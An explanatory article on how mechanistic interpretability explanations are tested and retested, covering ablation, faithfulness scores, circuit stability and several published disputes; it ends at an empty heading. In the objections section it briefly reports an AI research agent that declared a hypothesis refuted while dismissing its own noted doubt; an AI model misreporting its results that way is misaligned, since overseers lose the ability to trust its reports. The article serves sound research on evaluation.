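# Separating those who propose interpretability explanations from those who try to break them

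## What an interpretability explanation claims, and who usually tests it

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the computation inside it. Engineers design a network's layout and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. Researchers look for structure in the trained network, and may report that one component detects negation, or that a handful of components together identify who received a gift in a story. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how people hope to use such findings to predict and control AI systems. How far anyone can rely on a finding depends on how researchers tested it, and the team that proposes an explanation usually picks the tests.

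### The parts of a network

Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). An attention head takes information from the vector at one token and adds it to the vector at another. The MLP processes each token's vector separately, and the units inside it are called neurons. The numbers that a head, MLP or neuron produces on a given input are its activations.

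Components add to the vectors and do not overwrite them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this running sum, the "residual stream", central to how the field describes transformers. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (A_k + M_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector, $A_k$ the combined output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $M_k$ the output of that layer's MLP. After the last layer the network converts the sum into a score for every possible next token. Since the stream is a sum, a researcher can take out one term, or swap in a different one, and watch what happens to the scores.

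Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe an invented network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in its first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Nothing else in the network is involved. The head, the neuron and the connections between them form a circuit, meaning a subset of a network's parts and connections said to carry out one behaviour, though real circuits are much messier.

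One reason is that many real neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations said to stand for one concept. Elhage and colleagues noticed a similar crowding in the residual stream. A typical MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have fed into the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. To separate overlapping features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites each set of activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. A person or another AI model then labels the dictionary's entries.

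### Experiments on the parts

Ablation means removing a part's contribution. An experimenter can replace it with zero, with its average, or with its value on a different, randomly drawn input (resample ablation). Activation patching is the more general technique of copying an activation from one run of the network into another.

Which components an experiment identifies can depend on the direction in which activations are copied. In one example, the clean input is "Nobel Peace" and the corrupted input is two random words. If the experimenter runs the clean phrase and substitutes corrupted activations one at a time, replacing the head, the neuron or either word's starting vector makes "Prize" disappear. If the experimenter instead runs the random words and restores clean activations one at a time, restoring the neuron brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head does not. The restored head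 delivers "Nobel" to a position that still holds a random second word, and the neuron needs both "Nobel" and "Peace". Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an AND gate. For an OR gate, where either of two parts is enough, the restoring experiment is the one that finds both.

To test a whole circuit $C$, researchers replace everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. One common score is

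$$F(C) = \frac{\text{average performance with everything outside } C \text{ replaced}}{\text{average performance of the full network}}$$

This ratio measures what is usually called faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full network's behaviour on a task. Barez and colleagues call it a sufficiency score and reserve "faithful" for circuits that are both sufficient and necessary. They add that published circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

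### Five claims in one explanation

"The head and the neuron produce 'Prize'" sounds like one statement. It bundles at least five, and each can be wrong while others hold.

| Claim | In the example | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| This part matters | The head contributes to "Prize" | Replacing the head's output changes nothing |
| These parts suffice | Head and neuron give "Prize" on their own | "Prize" vanishes when the experimenter scrambles the rest of the network |
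| Nothing else matters | No other part raises or lowers "Prize" | "Prize" survives without the head and neuron, or some other head lowers its score |
| The parts compute this algorithm | The head carries the previous word, and the neuron detects the pair | The head's output on "Nobel" plus a random word will not do as a substitute |
| The account holds on new inputs | The same parts act wherever "Prize" follows "Peace" | "Prize" also follows "Peace" where "Nobel" stands several words earlier |

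Showing that a circuit is sufficient does not show that nothing else matters. Some attention heads consistently push against the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a circuit with half of the helpful parts and none of the harmful ones can therefore seem to recover the network's full performance. Such a circuit gets an excellent faithfulness score despite omitting many parts that affect the answer.

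The claim about the algorithm goes beyond a list of parts. An ordinary patching experiment shows that something important passes through the head. To show that it is the word "Nobel", an experimenter has to vary everything else the head might carry and find that this makes no difference. On new inputs, Heimersheim and Nanda state bluntly that patching results cover only the distribution of prompts in the experiment.

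### Four ways an explanation can fail

An explanation can be false, incomplete, not unique, or narrower than stated.

A false explanation assigns part of a network a role it does not play. Researchers have deliberately produced extreme cases by applying interpretability methods to networks that contain nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment, in which standard analysis found regions of a dead fish's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper's demonstration uses BERT, a language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. Given 300 sentences from film reviews, the network still yielded apparent traces of positive and negative sentiment. A standard statistical correction would remove some of these, but the paper lists similar results for sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery that are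 harder to dismiss.

Incomplete explanations include some of the parts that matter but leave out others. Backup heads are the best-known cause of this problem. In the circuit for indirect-object identification (finishing "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary"), they take over when an experimenter disables the main heads. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

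Sometimes more than one explanation fits the evidence equally well. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that pushes the Spanish translation towards the masculine "el" could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and those data can't settle which. The model is biased under the first reading but not the second. An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence is enough to single it out, and in some cases the evidence is provably not enough.

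An explanation is narrower than stated when it holds for the inputs its proposers examined but not for others they meant it to cover. Lee and colleagues describe an SAE feature for refusing requests, which researchers found using chat-formatted text. The feature failed to carry over when the same model processed ordinary web text.

Cases can fall under more than one heading, or move between them. Once somebody collects sentences about male nurses, one description of the translation neuron will fit best and the other will be wrong. The distinctions still matter because a later researcher can build on an incomplete circuit but not on a false one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* instead sorts failures by statistical cause: estimation error, poor fit, non-identifiability, and a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made. Any of these could make an explanation false.

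### Proposer, refuter and judge

Testing an explanation involves a proposer, a refuter and a judge, each of which can be a person, a team or an AI system. The proposer puts forward the explanation. The refuter tries to show that it is false, is incomplete or applies to fewer cases than stated. The judge decides whether the refuter succeeded, using rules set before or after the attempt.

In a typical paper, one team finds the circuit, chooses the ablations meant to threaten it, and decides what faithfulness score counts as good. Often no one does the refuter's job. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten well-known interpretability papers and found none with a dedicated test that could have falsified its causal claim; three had a partial check of how sensitive the result was to assumptions. Lin and Liu picked the ten by hand and only one person coded them, so the count is weak evidence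 about the field at large.

Peer reviewers mostly assess the tests that a team reports and do not run new ones. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism, until a third found both partly right and their methods not comparable. Judging papers is hard even with a written rubric. When Lin and Liu had two people code 30 papers independently, the coders agreed on falsifiability for 77 per cent of papers, but on whether the paper disclosed its assumptions for only 57 per cent. After allowing for chance, agreement on disclosure was poor (a kappa of 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement). The coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

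### The argument for separating the jobs

One reason to have someone other than the proposer try to refute an explanation is that any test involves many free choices. An experimenter picks the prompts, the corrupted inputs, the kind of ablation and the metric, and reasonable people pick differently. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much these choices matter for indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied language model. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all drawn from published practice, and turned each resulting circuit into a short standard statement of where in the network the behaviour happens and how many parts it involves. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73 per cent of the time. In the most common statement, the behaviour happens in early layers, while in the second most common it happens in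 late ones. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections.

Some of that instability comes from circuits of different sizes. When size is held fixed and left out of the statement, disagreement drops to 27 per cent, which is lower than for random circuits of the same size. More than half of the combinations produced no circuit and were not counted, and the study covers only one model and one task. Fixing the metric reduced disagreement most, to 59 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for fixing the ablation and 72 per cent for fixing the prompts. However, Mahale's grid had only two sets of prompts, and prompts can matter far more. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026), a score meant to find the heads behind social bias depended mostly on which prompts were used.

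The argument also assumes that a proposer, even an honest one, has a reason to stop at a favourable result. Researchers who get a disappointing score check the code and rethink the metric, while those who get a good one put it in the paper. Suppose a false explanation has a 20 per cent chance of passing under any one reasonable set-up. A proposer who tries ten independent set-ups will see at least one pass with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89 per cent. Real set-ups overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but trying more of them still makes a pass more likely.

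Evidence that interpretability researchers behave this way is indirect. Barez and colleagues list cherry-picked examples and missing baselines among the field's current problems. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) warned that judging by eye can act as "a Rorschach test for a researcher", whether or not the researcher intends it. Lan and colleagues cite a similar worry from *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) about how much room limited validation leaves for subjective interpretation. None of these works measures how often a proposer tried several set-ups and reported the best.

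Finally, a refuter gains credit by finding failures, and so has a motive to look for them in set-ups that the proposer never tried. Lin and Liu's audit provides slight evidence of this. Only two of the ten papers clearly separated a good validation score from the assumptions needed to interpret it causally, and the main purpose of both was to show how such scores mislead. If all three premises hold, an explanation that has survived a motivated opponent deserves more confidence than one that has survived only its author's own checks.

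This argument has a gap. The first two premises show that a proposer should not choose tests after seeing results, but a proposer can avoid that alone by committing to a plan in advance. Mahale did so, and drafted two abstracts before the main run, one for each possible outcome. Justifying a second person requires another premise, that proposers plan gentler tests than opponents would.

### Objections

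Separating the people who propose an explanation from those who test it loses knowledge. Lan and colleagues observe that much of what people know about a result is in blog posts, chat servers and private correspondence, and that experienced practitioners spot problems the paper itself would not reveal. The person who spent months on a circuit probably has the best idea of where it is weak, and an outsider starts without any of this knowledge.

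Outsiders can also get the retest wrong. A refuter might restore the head in the "Nobel Peace" network, see no "Prize", and conclude that the head is irrelevant. That conclusion would be wrong even though the experiment ran correctly, because the head and the second word work as an AND gate, so restoring the head alone is not enough. Similarly, disabling an important part may barely change the output if backup heads take over. Software can also fail. One of the seven circuit-finding methods in the library Mahale used crashed on every run of the library's own standard task.

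Refuters can be biased too. The arithmetic for proposers applies in reverse. If a true explanation has a 10 per cent chance of failing under any one set-up, a refuter who tries ten independent set-ups will find a failure about 65 per cent of the time. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case outside interpretability in which an AI agent reported "hypothesis refuted" because no model passed 85 per cent accuracy on data the agent had generated. Accuracy had reached 100 per cent on an earlier version of the data with a stronger signal. The agent noted in its log that the new data might be too hard, but dismissed the possibility for irrelevant reasons. This is only one case, but people can also be tempted to accept a refutation too quickly.

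People who try to refute explanations may have methods of their own to promote. Leavitt and Morcos note that some critics of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision, used the flaws they found to design replacements, in which other researchers later found serious limitations too. Leavitt and Morcos take this as a sign of healthy iteration, but it also means that refuters' findings need independent checking as much as proposers' do. When a retest disagrees with the original, the disagreement alone does not show which team made the mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a similar problem in neuroscience, a 2020 study in which research groups given the same brain-imaging dataset and question reached different results.

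## Circuit claims that other groups retested

### The indirect-object circuit

Two teams can disagree about a circuit without either being mistaken, if their tests had the network do different things. This happened with the circuit for indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small, which by 2024 researchers had studied more than any other circuit in a language model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, set out to explain how the network finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the other.

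Their proposed procedure has three steps: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. Working backwards from the output, they traced this procedure to 26 attention heads. Heads called name movers copy a name from earlier in the sentence into the prediction. Other heads detect that "John" has already appeared, and a third group passes this information to the name movers, which then attend to "Mary" instead. The 26 also include the backup heads and a couple of heads that make the right answer less likely.

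To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues measured how far the network's score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "John". The full network's average margin is 3.56. They replaced every attention head outside the circuit with its average output on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The margin changed by 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of the full network's margin. They left all the MLPs intact, and the network can't do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer.

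Wang's team also tried to break their own circuit. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full network, reasoning that if the circuit contained everything relevant, both should get worse by the same amount. Both did when the heads were chosen at random, but when a search algorithm chose heads to make the results differ, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the original margin. A simpler circuit, with no backup heads and none of the heads that oppose the answer, came within 0.1 of the full network's margin. It scored better on faithfulness than the team's main circuit, but the team could more easily show that it was incomplete.

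One experiment supported the three-step procedure more directly. If the network discards repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When the team added a sentence saying that Mary had a good day, GPT-2 small wrongly gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23 per cent of the time. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, it made this error only 0.4 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing about the circuit.

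### Same circuit, different score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the ablation procedures in seven earlier papers and found that no two were the same. They then varied the procedure used to test the indirect-object circuit while keeping the circuit itself fixed. Several seemingly minor differences in procedure changed the circuit's score.

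| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Cut individual connections instead of replacing whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Substitute activations from another sentence instead of an average | Lower, though clearly so only for whole heads |
| Ablate at every position in the sentence, not only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the average from more three-name sentences | Higher |
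| Use only sentences that name the giver first | Higher than for sentences that name the receiver first |
| Work out a percentage for each sentence, then average | Substantially higher |

The last row concerns only the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full network scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one sentence and by 1 on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. Averaging the margins first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Wang's team averaged the margins first, which gives the lower score on their data.

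Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections acting at particular positions in the sentence, but they tested it by replacing whole heads. In the test that best matches their description, the median score was well above 100 per cent, which means the stripped-down network's output favours "Mary" more strongly than the full network's does. A circuit that scores above 100 per cent is no more faithful than one that falls below it by the same amount.

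An average can also hide large errors in both directions. Even with the test held fixed, scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned as much as 50 percentage points. A few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent, probably because the full network hardly preferred either name, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. Miller's team concluded that the circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual sentences, and they urged researchers to report the worst case as well.

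Two other circuits were just as sensitive. Heimersheim and a co-author found the first in a four-layer network, where it fills in the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. It scored low when the test covered only the positions named in the circuit, which suggests that important computation happens at other positions in the text. The second circuit recalls which sport an athlete plays. Its accuracy fell to zero under resample ablation but was far higher under mean ablation. The resampled activations always came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so they pointed to a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues do not count this as a refutation, because the researchers who proposed the circuit were looking for where recall happens and never said they had found every part.

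Miller's team investigated why the choice of ablation matters so much using tiny transformers that a program called Tracr compiles from hand-written code, so the correct algorithm is known. One of these networks reports, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are x's. To compute that fraction, it needs the position of each letter, which is the only information one of its connections supplies. Setting the signal on that connection to zero removes the information, but swapping in the signal from another input changes nothing, because the third letter is third in every input.

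Whether that connection belongs to the circuit therefore depends on the ablation. An earlier team had included it in the answer key when they used Tracr networks to compare three automated methods for finding circuits. The methods relied on resample ablation or an approximation of it, which can't detect the connection, so all three were wrongly judged to have missed part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues removed the connection from the key and applied all three methods to connections, and each then recovered the circuit perfectly.

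The indirect-object score has the same ambiguity. Setting activations to zero also destroys the information that a name should come next, while replacing them with their average over sentences with other names keeps it. The 87 per cent therefore measures only how much of the network's preference between the two names these heads account for when the network already predicts a name and its MLPs are intact.

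There was little dispute over this. The original paper had reported its own gaps, and Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote it, helped Miller's team reproduce his later work on automated circuit discovery. The retest showed that the score depends on the test as well as the circuit, but not that the name movers do something other than move names. The explanation failed in two of the four possible ways, since it was incomplete and held more narrowly than its headline number suggested.

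### Searching for the circuit again

Wang's team found their circuit by hand. Automated methods score each connection by importance and keep the highest-scoring ones, so it is easy to repeat a search and check whether it finds the same circuit. Mahale did this with the 15,840 combinations run on the indirect-object task. Earlier, in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) kept the settings fixed and varied only the data. They drew 100 new datasets from the original by sampling with replacement, and ran the search on each. They did this for three tasks, including indirect-object identification, in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2.

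They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index averaged 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72 per cent of their connections. Rewording the prompts changed the result less, with an average of 0.80.

Some of this instability comes from the network and some from the search. When Méloux and colleagues computed the exact importance of every connection in GPT-2 small, it varied widely between inputs, with a standard deviation of around half the mean. With the fast approximation that researchers use in larger models, the standard deviation was often above the mean. A search then ranks thousands of these noisy scores and keeps only the top ones, so small changes in the data move connections in and out of the circuit.

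Changing the settings had larger effects. On the indirect-object task in the chat-tuned Llama model, one setting produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.07 with the most typical one. But every circuit in that comparison disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of inputs, so the low overlap is not very surprising. There is stronger evidence from a task in which the model has to complete a year so that it is later than one in the prompt. Most of the circuits there agreed with the model on about 80 per cent of inputs, and one of those still had an overlap of only 0.09 with the typical circuit.

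Méloux and colleagues note that unstable results would be expected if several circuits explained the behaviour equally well, but could also come from too little data or a poor approximation. Their index counts every connection equally, so it could be low even if the central connections are stable and only peripheral ones change. They tentatively suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They tested automated searches, so their results don't directly count against the 26 heads.

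A high overlap can also mislead. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs, one in the ordinary way and another with 75 per cent of its weights held at zero. They then compared the ten most important attention heads in each. Many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties in order of head number, so both lists could contain the same heads only because of their numbering. With ties broken this way, the overlap was 0.67, high enough to suggest a shared circuit. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, it fell to 0.03.

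They also searched the same network twice and compared the resulting groups of connections. The overlap was 0.78 to 0.80, but random selections of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77 in the 75 per cent sparse network. An overlap of 0.8 is only strong evidence if chance would produce a much lower one, so a threshold like the one Méloux and colleagues propose needs a random baseline.

Other claims in Sheng and Fu's experiments held up better. Some components appeared in the circuits for proofs that combine several rules but not in those for the separate rules. Removing these components from the sparse network cut accuracy on combined proofs from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94 per cent, depending on the task. Accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed above 99 per cent. It may be easier to establish what a group of components does than exactly which components belong to it.

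### Where a network stores a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, made a claim about location. They wanted to know where a network keeps a fact such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, and they developed a method called causal tracing to find out. It runs the network three times. The first run is normal. In the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the words "The Space Needle", and the network usually loses the answer. The third run keeps the noise but restores one internal state from the first run. The effect of that state is

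$$\text{effect} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, state restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

The noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability of giving the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. When Meng's team restored only the contribution of the MLPs around that place, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the network processes the last token of the subject's name.

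Meng and colleagues then tried to confirm this by editing the network. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP layer so that, for example, the network places the Space Needle in Paris even when the question is reworded. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, much as causal tracing had indicated. The team took this match as evidence that they understood both where the network stores facts and how.

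That match was between averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, looked at facts one at a time. Tracing points to different layers for different facts. If it finds where the network stores a fact, editing that layer should work especially well for that fact. They traced 652 facts known to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and edited each fact at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

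At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent. Tracing located many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing methods that change layers 4 to 9 could overwrite them.

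One weakness of these figures is that ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last. When almost every edit succeeds, there is very little variation for location to explain, and much of that 94.7 per cent may reflect the failures in the last layer. Hase's team repeated the analysis with stricter measures of success, a second model and a second dataset. They also tried four editing methods and four more editing tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most in an artificial task that used the same noisy inputs as causal tracing.

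Hase and colleagues discussed the methods and their conclusions with Meng and Bau. They concluded that causal tracing and editing measure different things, not that tracing was wrong. Tracing shows which states carry information about a fact while the network is running, whereas editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to. Meng's team had already conjectured something similar, that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact. If so, a successful edit shows only that a layer can hold a fact, and is no evidence that the layer held it before the edit. The claim about mid-layer MLPs may still be right, but it would have only one of its two original lines of evidence.

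### Edits that work anywhere

Researchers still commonly used editing to support claims about location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this method on a different kind of claim. Earlier researchers had found 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Pushing those activations in the "true" direction made the model's answers more truthful, which seemed to show that the model represents truthfulness in those heads.

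As an obvious first control, Wang and Veitch applied the same method to 16 randomly chosen heads and repeated this 16 times. The original heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Someone trying to refute the claim could reasonably have stopped there.

Wang and Veitch suspected, however, that the method suited the original heads only because the earlier team had used the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the push. The same push might work poorly on other heads. They therefore used pairs of truthful and untruthful answers to train the best edit they could find for any given set of heads. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the original 16, and both came close to an edit that could use every head. When they drew 24 heads at random and edited each on its own, five matched the edit that could use every head, and none of the five had stood out in the original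 search.

The original heads may still have something to do with truthfulness, since they kept a small advantage when the model chose between fixed answers instead of writing its own. But training an edit may install a behaviour in places that played no part in it before, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the behaviour was already located there. If editing works at many unrelated places, its success at one proposed place doesn't set that place apart. The experiment covers one model and one set of 817 questions, and other behaviours might be easier to locate.

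### A direction that seems to carry the answer

Optimised interventions cause a similar problem at a finer scale. Researchers often claim that a network represents a concept along one direction in a component's activations, and test this by patching only that direction. They run the network on one input, replace the part of the activation along that direction with the corresponding part from another input, and check whether the output changes as if the concept had changed.

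Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can pass this test even though the direction plays no such role in the network's normal computation. A two-dimensional example is enough to see how. Let the activation be a pair of numbers $(u, w)$. The first, $u$, tracks the concept and is 1 on input A and −1 on input B, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second, $w$, does affect the output, but it is 0 on every ordinary input. The real computation takes another route, through a signal $s$ that is also 1 on A and −1 on B. The output is

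$$y = s + 2w$$

so it is 1 on A and −1 on B. Now run the network on A and patch in activations from B, along a direction at angle $\theta$ to the $u$ axis. The difference between the two activations is $(-2, 0)$, and the part of it that lies along the chosen direction is $-2\cos\theta\,(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Adding this to A's activation leaves $w = -\sin 2\theta$, and the output becomes

$$y = 1 - 2\sin 2\theta$$

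| Direction patched | Activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $u$ alone (0°) | $(-1, 0)$ | 1, no change |
| $w$ alone (90°) | $(1, 0)$ | 1, no change |
| Halfway between (45°) | $(0, -1)$ | −1, the same as on B |

Patching along the $u$ axis or the $w$ axis alone has no effect. Patching along the direction halfway between them adds part of the difference in $u$ to $w$, and the output flips exactly as if the concept had changed. Throughout, $s$, which produces the answer in normal operation, stays at 1. Makelov and colleagues call the route through $w$ a "dormant parallel pathway".

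A researcher would be unlikely to choose the 45° direction by accident, but an algorithm might well find it. Distributed alignment search, a widely discussed method, learns which direction to patch by looking for the one that changes the output in the desired way. In the example, $\sin 2\theta$ is largest at 45°, so a search for the strongest effect would find the misleading direction.

An experimenter could catch this error by patching the two parts of the direction separately and finding that neither works, or by noticing that $(0, -1)$ is not an activation that the network ever produces on its own. Makelov's team argued that subspace patching needs additional evidence before anyone concludes that the patched direction is the one the network uses, but they did not reject the method altogether.

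Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed this account of distributed alignment search in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Five of the seven people who wrote the reply had created the method, so its proposers were answering their critics. Wu and colleagues objected that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. A test based on the definition could then reject explanations that Makelov's team themselves would accept. Wu and colleagues also attributed the illusions found in real networks to how Makelov's team had trained and evaluated the method, but they credited the team with having moved the field forward.

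Part of the difficulty is that a pathway can be more or less dormant. Suppose $w$ is 0.2 on A and −0.2 on B, so it normally contributes little. Patching at 45° moves $w$ from 0.2 to −1.0, three times as far as usual. The direction does carry some of the concept, but the patch greatly exaggerates how much. Whether that counts as an illusion depends on where one sets the threshold, which more patching experiments cannot settle. On either side's account, showing that patching a direction changes the answer does not establish that the network represents the concept there.

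### Two accounts of the same multiplication

Lan and colleagues argue for auditing by citing two contradictory papers on small networks trained to multiply the elements of a group. For example, the six ways of rearranging three books on a shelf form a group. Multiplying $a$ by $b$ means applying rearrangement $b$ and then $a$, and the result is always one of the six. The network receives $a$ and $b$ and must output the result, $ab$.

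Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that such networks work with matrices. Each rearrangement of three books corresponds to a rotation or reflection of an equilateral triangle, which one can write as a two-by-two matrix $\rho$. On this account the network converts $a$ and $b$ into matrices, multiplies them, and compares the product with each possible answer $c$ by computing

$$\text{score}(c) = \operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right)$$

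where the trace, tr, is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The correct answer scores 2. Each of the five wrong answers scores 0 or −1, so the network picks the right one.

Stander and colleagues gave a different account in 2024, in which the network sorts rearrangements into classes called cosets. With three books, one way to sort the rearrangements is by where they send the book in third place. If $b$ moves the third book to first place, and $a$ moves whatever is in first place to second, then $ab$ moves the third book to second place. Only two of the six possible answers do this. Tracking the first book in the same way leaves only one. This method finds the right answer without multiplying matrices.

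The two accounts describe different algorithms, but they are hard to tell apart by looking at a network's weights. Let $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ be arrows of length 1 from the centre of the triangle to its corners. Then for any rearrangement $g$,

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\, v_k \cdot \rho(g)\, v_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ moves the book in place } j \text{ to place } k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

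The left-hand side uses only entries of the matrix, and the right-hand side is membership in a coset. A neuron that detects cosets will therefore fit the matrix description perfectly, apart from a constant. Researchers will find either matrices or cosets in its weights, depending on which they expect.

The third team, led by a different Wu, reconciled the two accounts in a single framework in 2025. They tested whether an explanation could be turned into a proof that a trained network reaches some minimum accuracy, using less computation than checking every pair of inputs. This is a more demanding test than whether the explanation fits the weights well. The combined account yielded useful guarantees for many of the networks they trained, but neither earlier account did so alone. Both original explanations were incomplete, though each had looked complete to the team that proposed it.

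## Feature and neuron descriptions that other groups retested

Many interpretability claims attach a short description, such as "song titles" or "days of the week", to a single neuron or SAE feature. To write one, researchers usually collect the passages that activate the neuron or feature most strongly and look for what they have in common. The description then stands for everything the neuron or feature does, including on text nobody looked at.

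### One neuron on four collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a problem with this method while using it themselves. They gave BERT 164,246 questions from Quora and looked at the ones that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the final layer. The top questions were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. When the team switched to sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber. In a sample of novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

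To see whether neuron 221 was unusual, the team picked other neurons at random. Two annotators read the ten top sentences for each neuron, along with lists of ten random sentences, without knowing which lists were which. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the neurons' lists but in only 14 per cent of the random ones, so the patterns were real. But they depended on the source of the text, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections. Random directions, which mix all the neurons in arbitrary proportions, produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82 per cent).

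Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of this to geometry. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each collection covers only a small region of the sentences that English allows. The Quora questions furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and resemble each other. For some neurons, a particular word did become steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. In the novels, 27 per cent of the word-neuron pairs the team examined showed this pattern, but only 7.4 per cent showed it in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

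Bolukbasi's team advised researchers to test every description on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) later studied neurons that predict one particular next word. It argued that its results were probably safe from the illusion, because such neurons should behave consistently in any context and its prompts came from a deliberately mixed collection of text. It conceded that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its peak activation in only one kind of text.

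### How a description can score well and still fail

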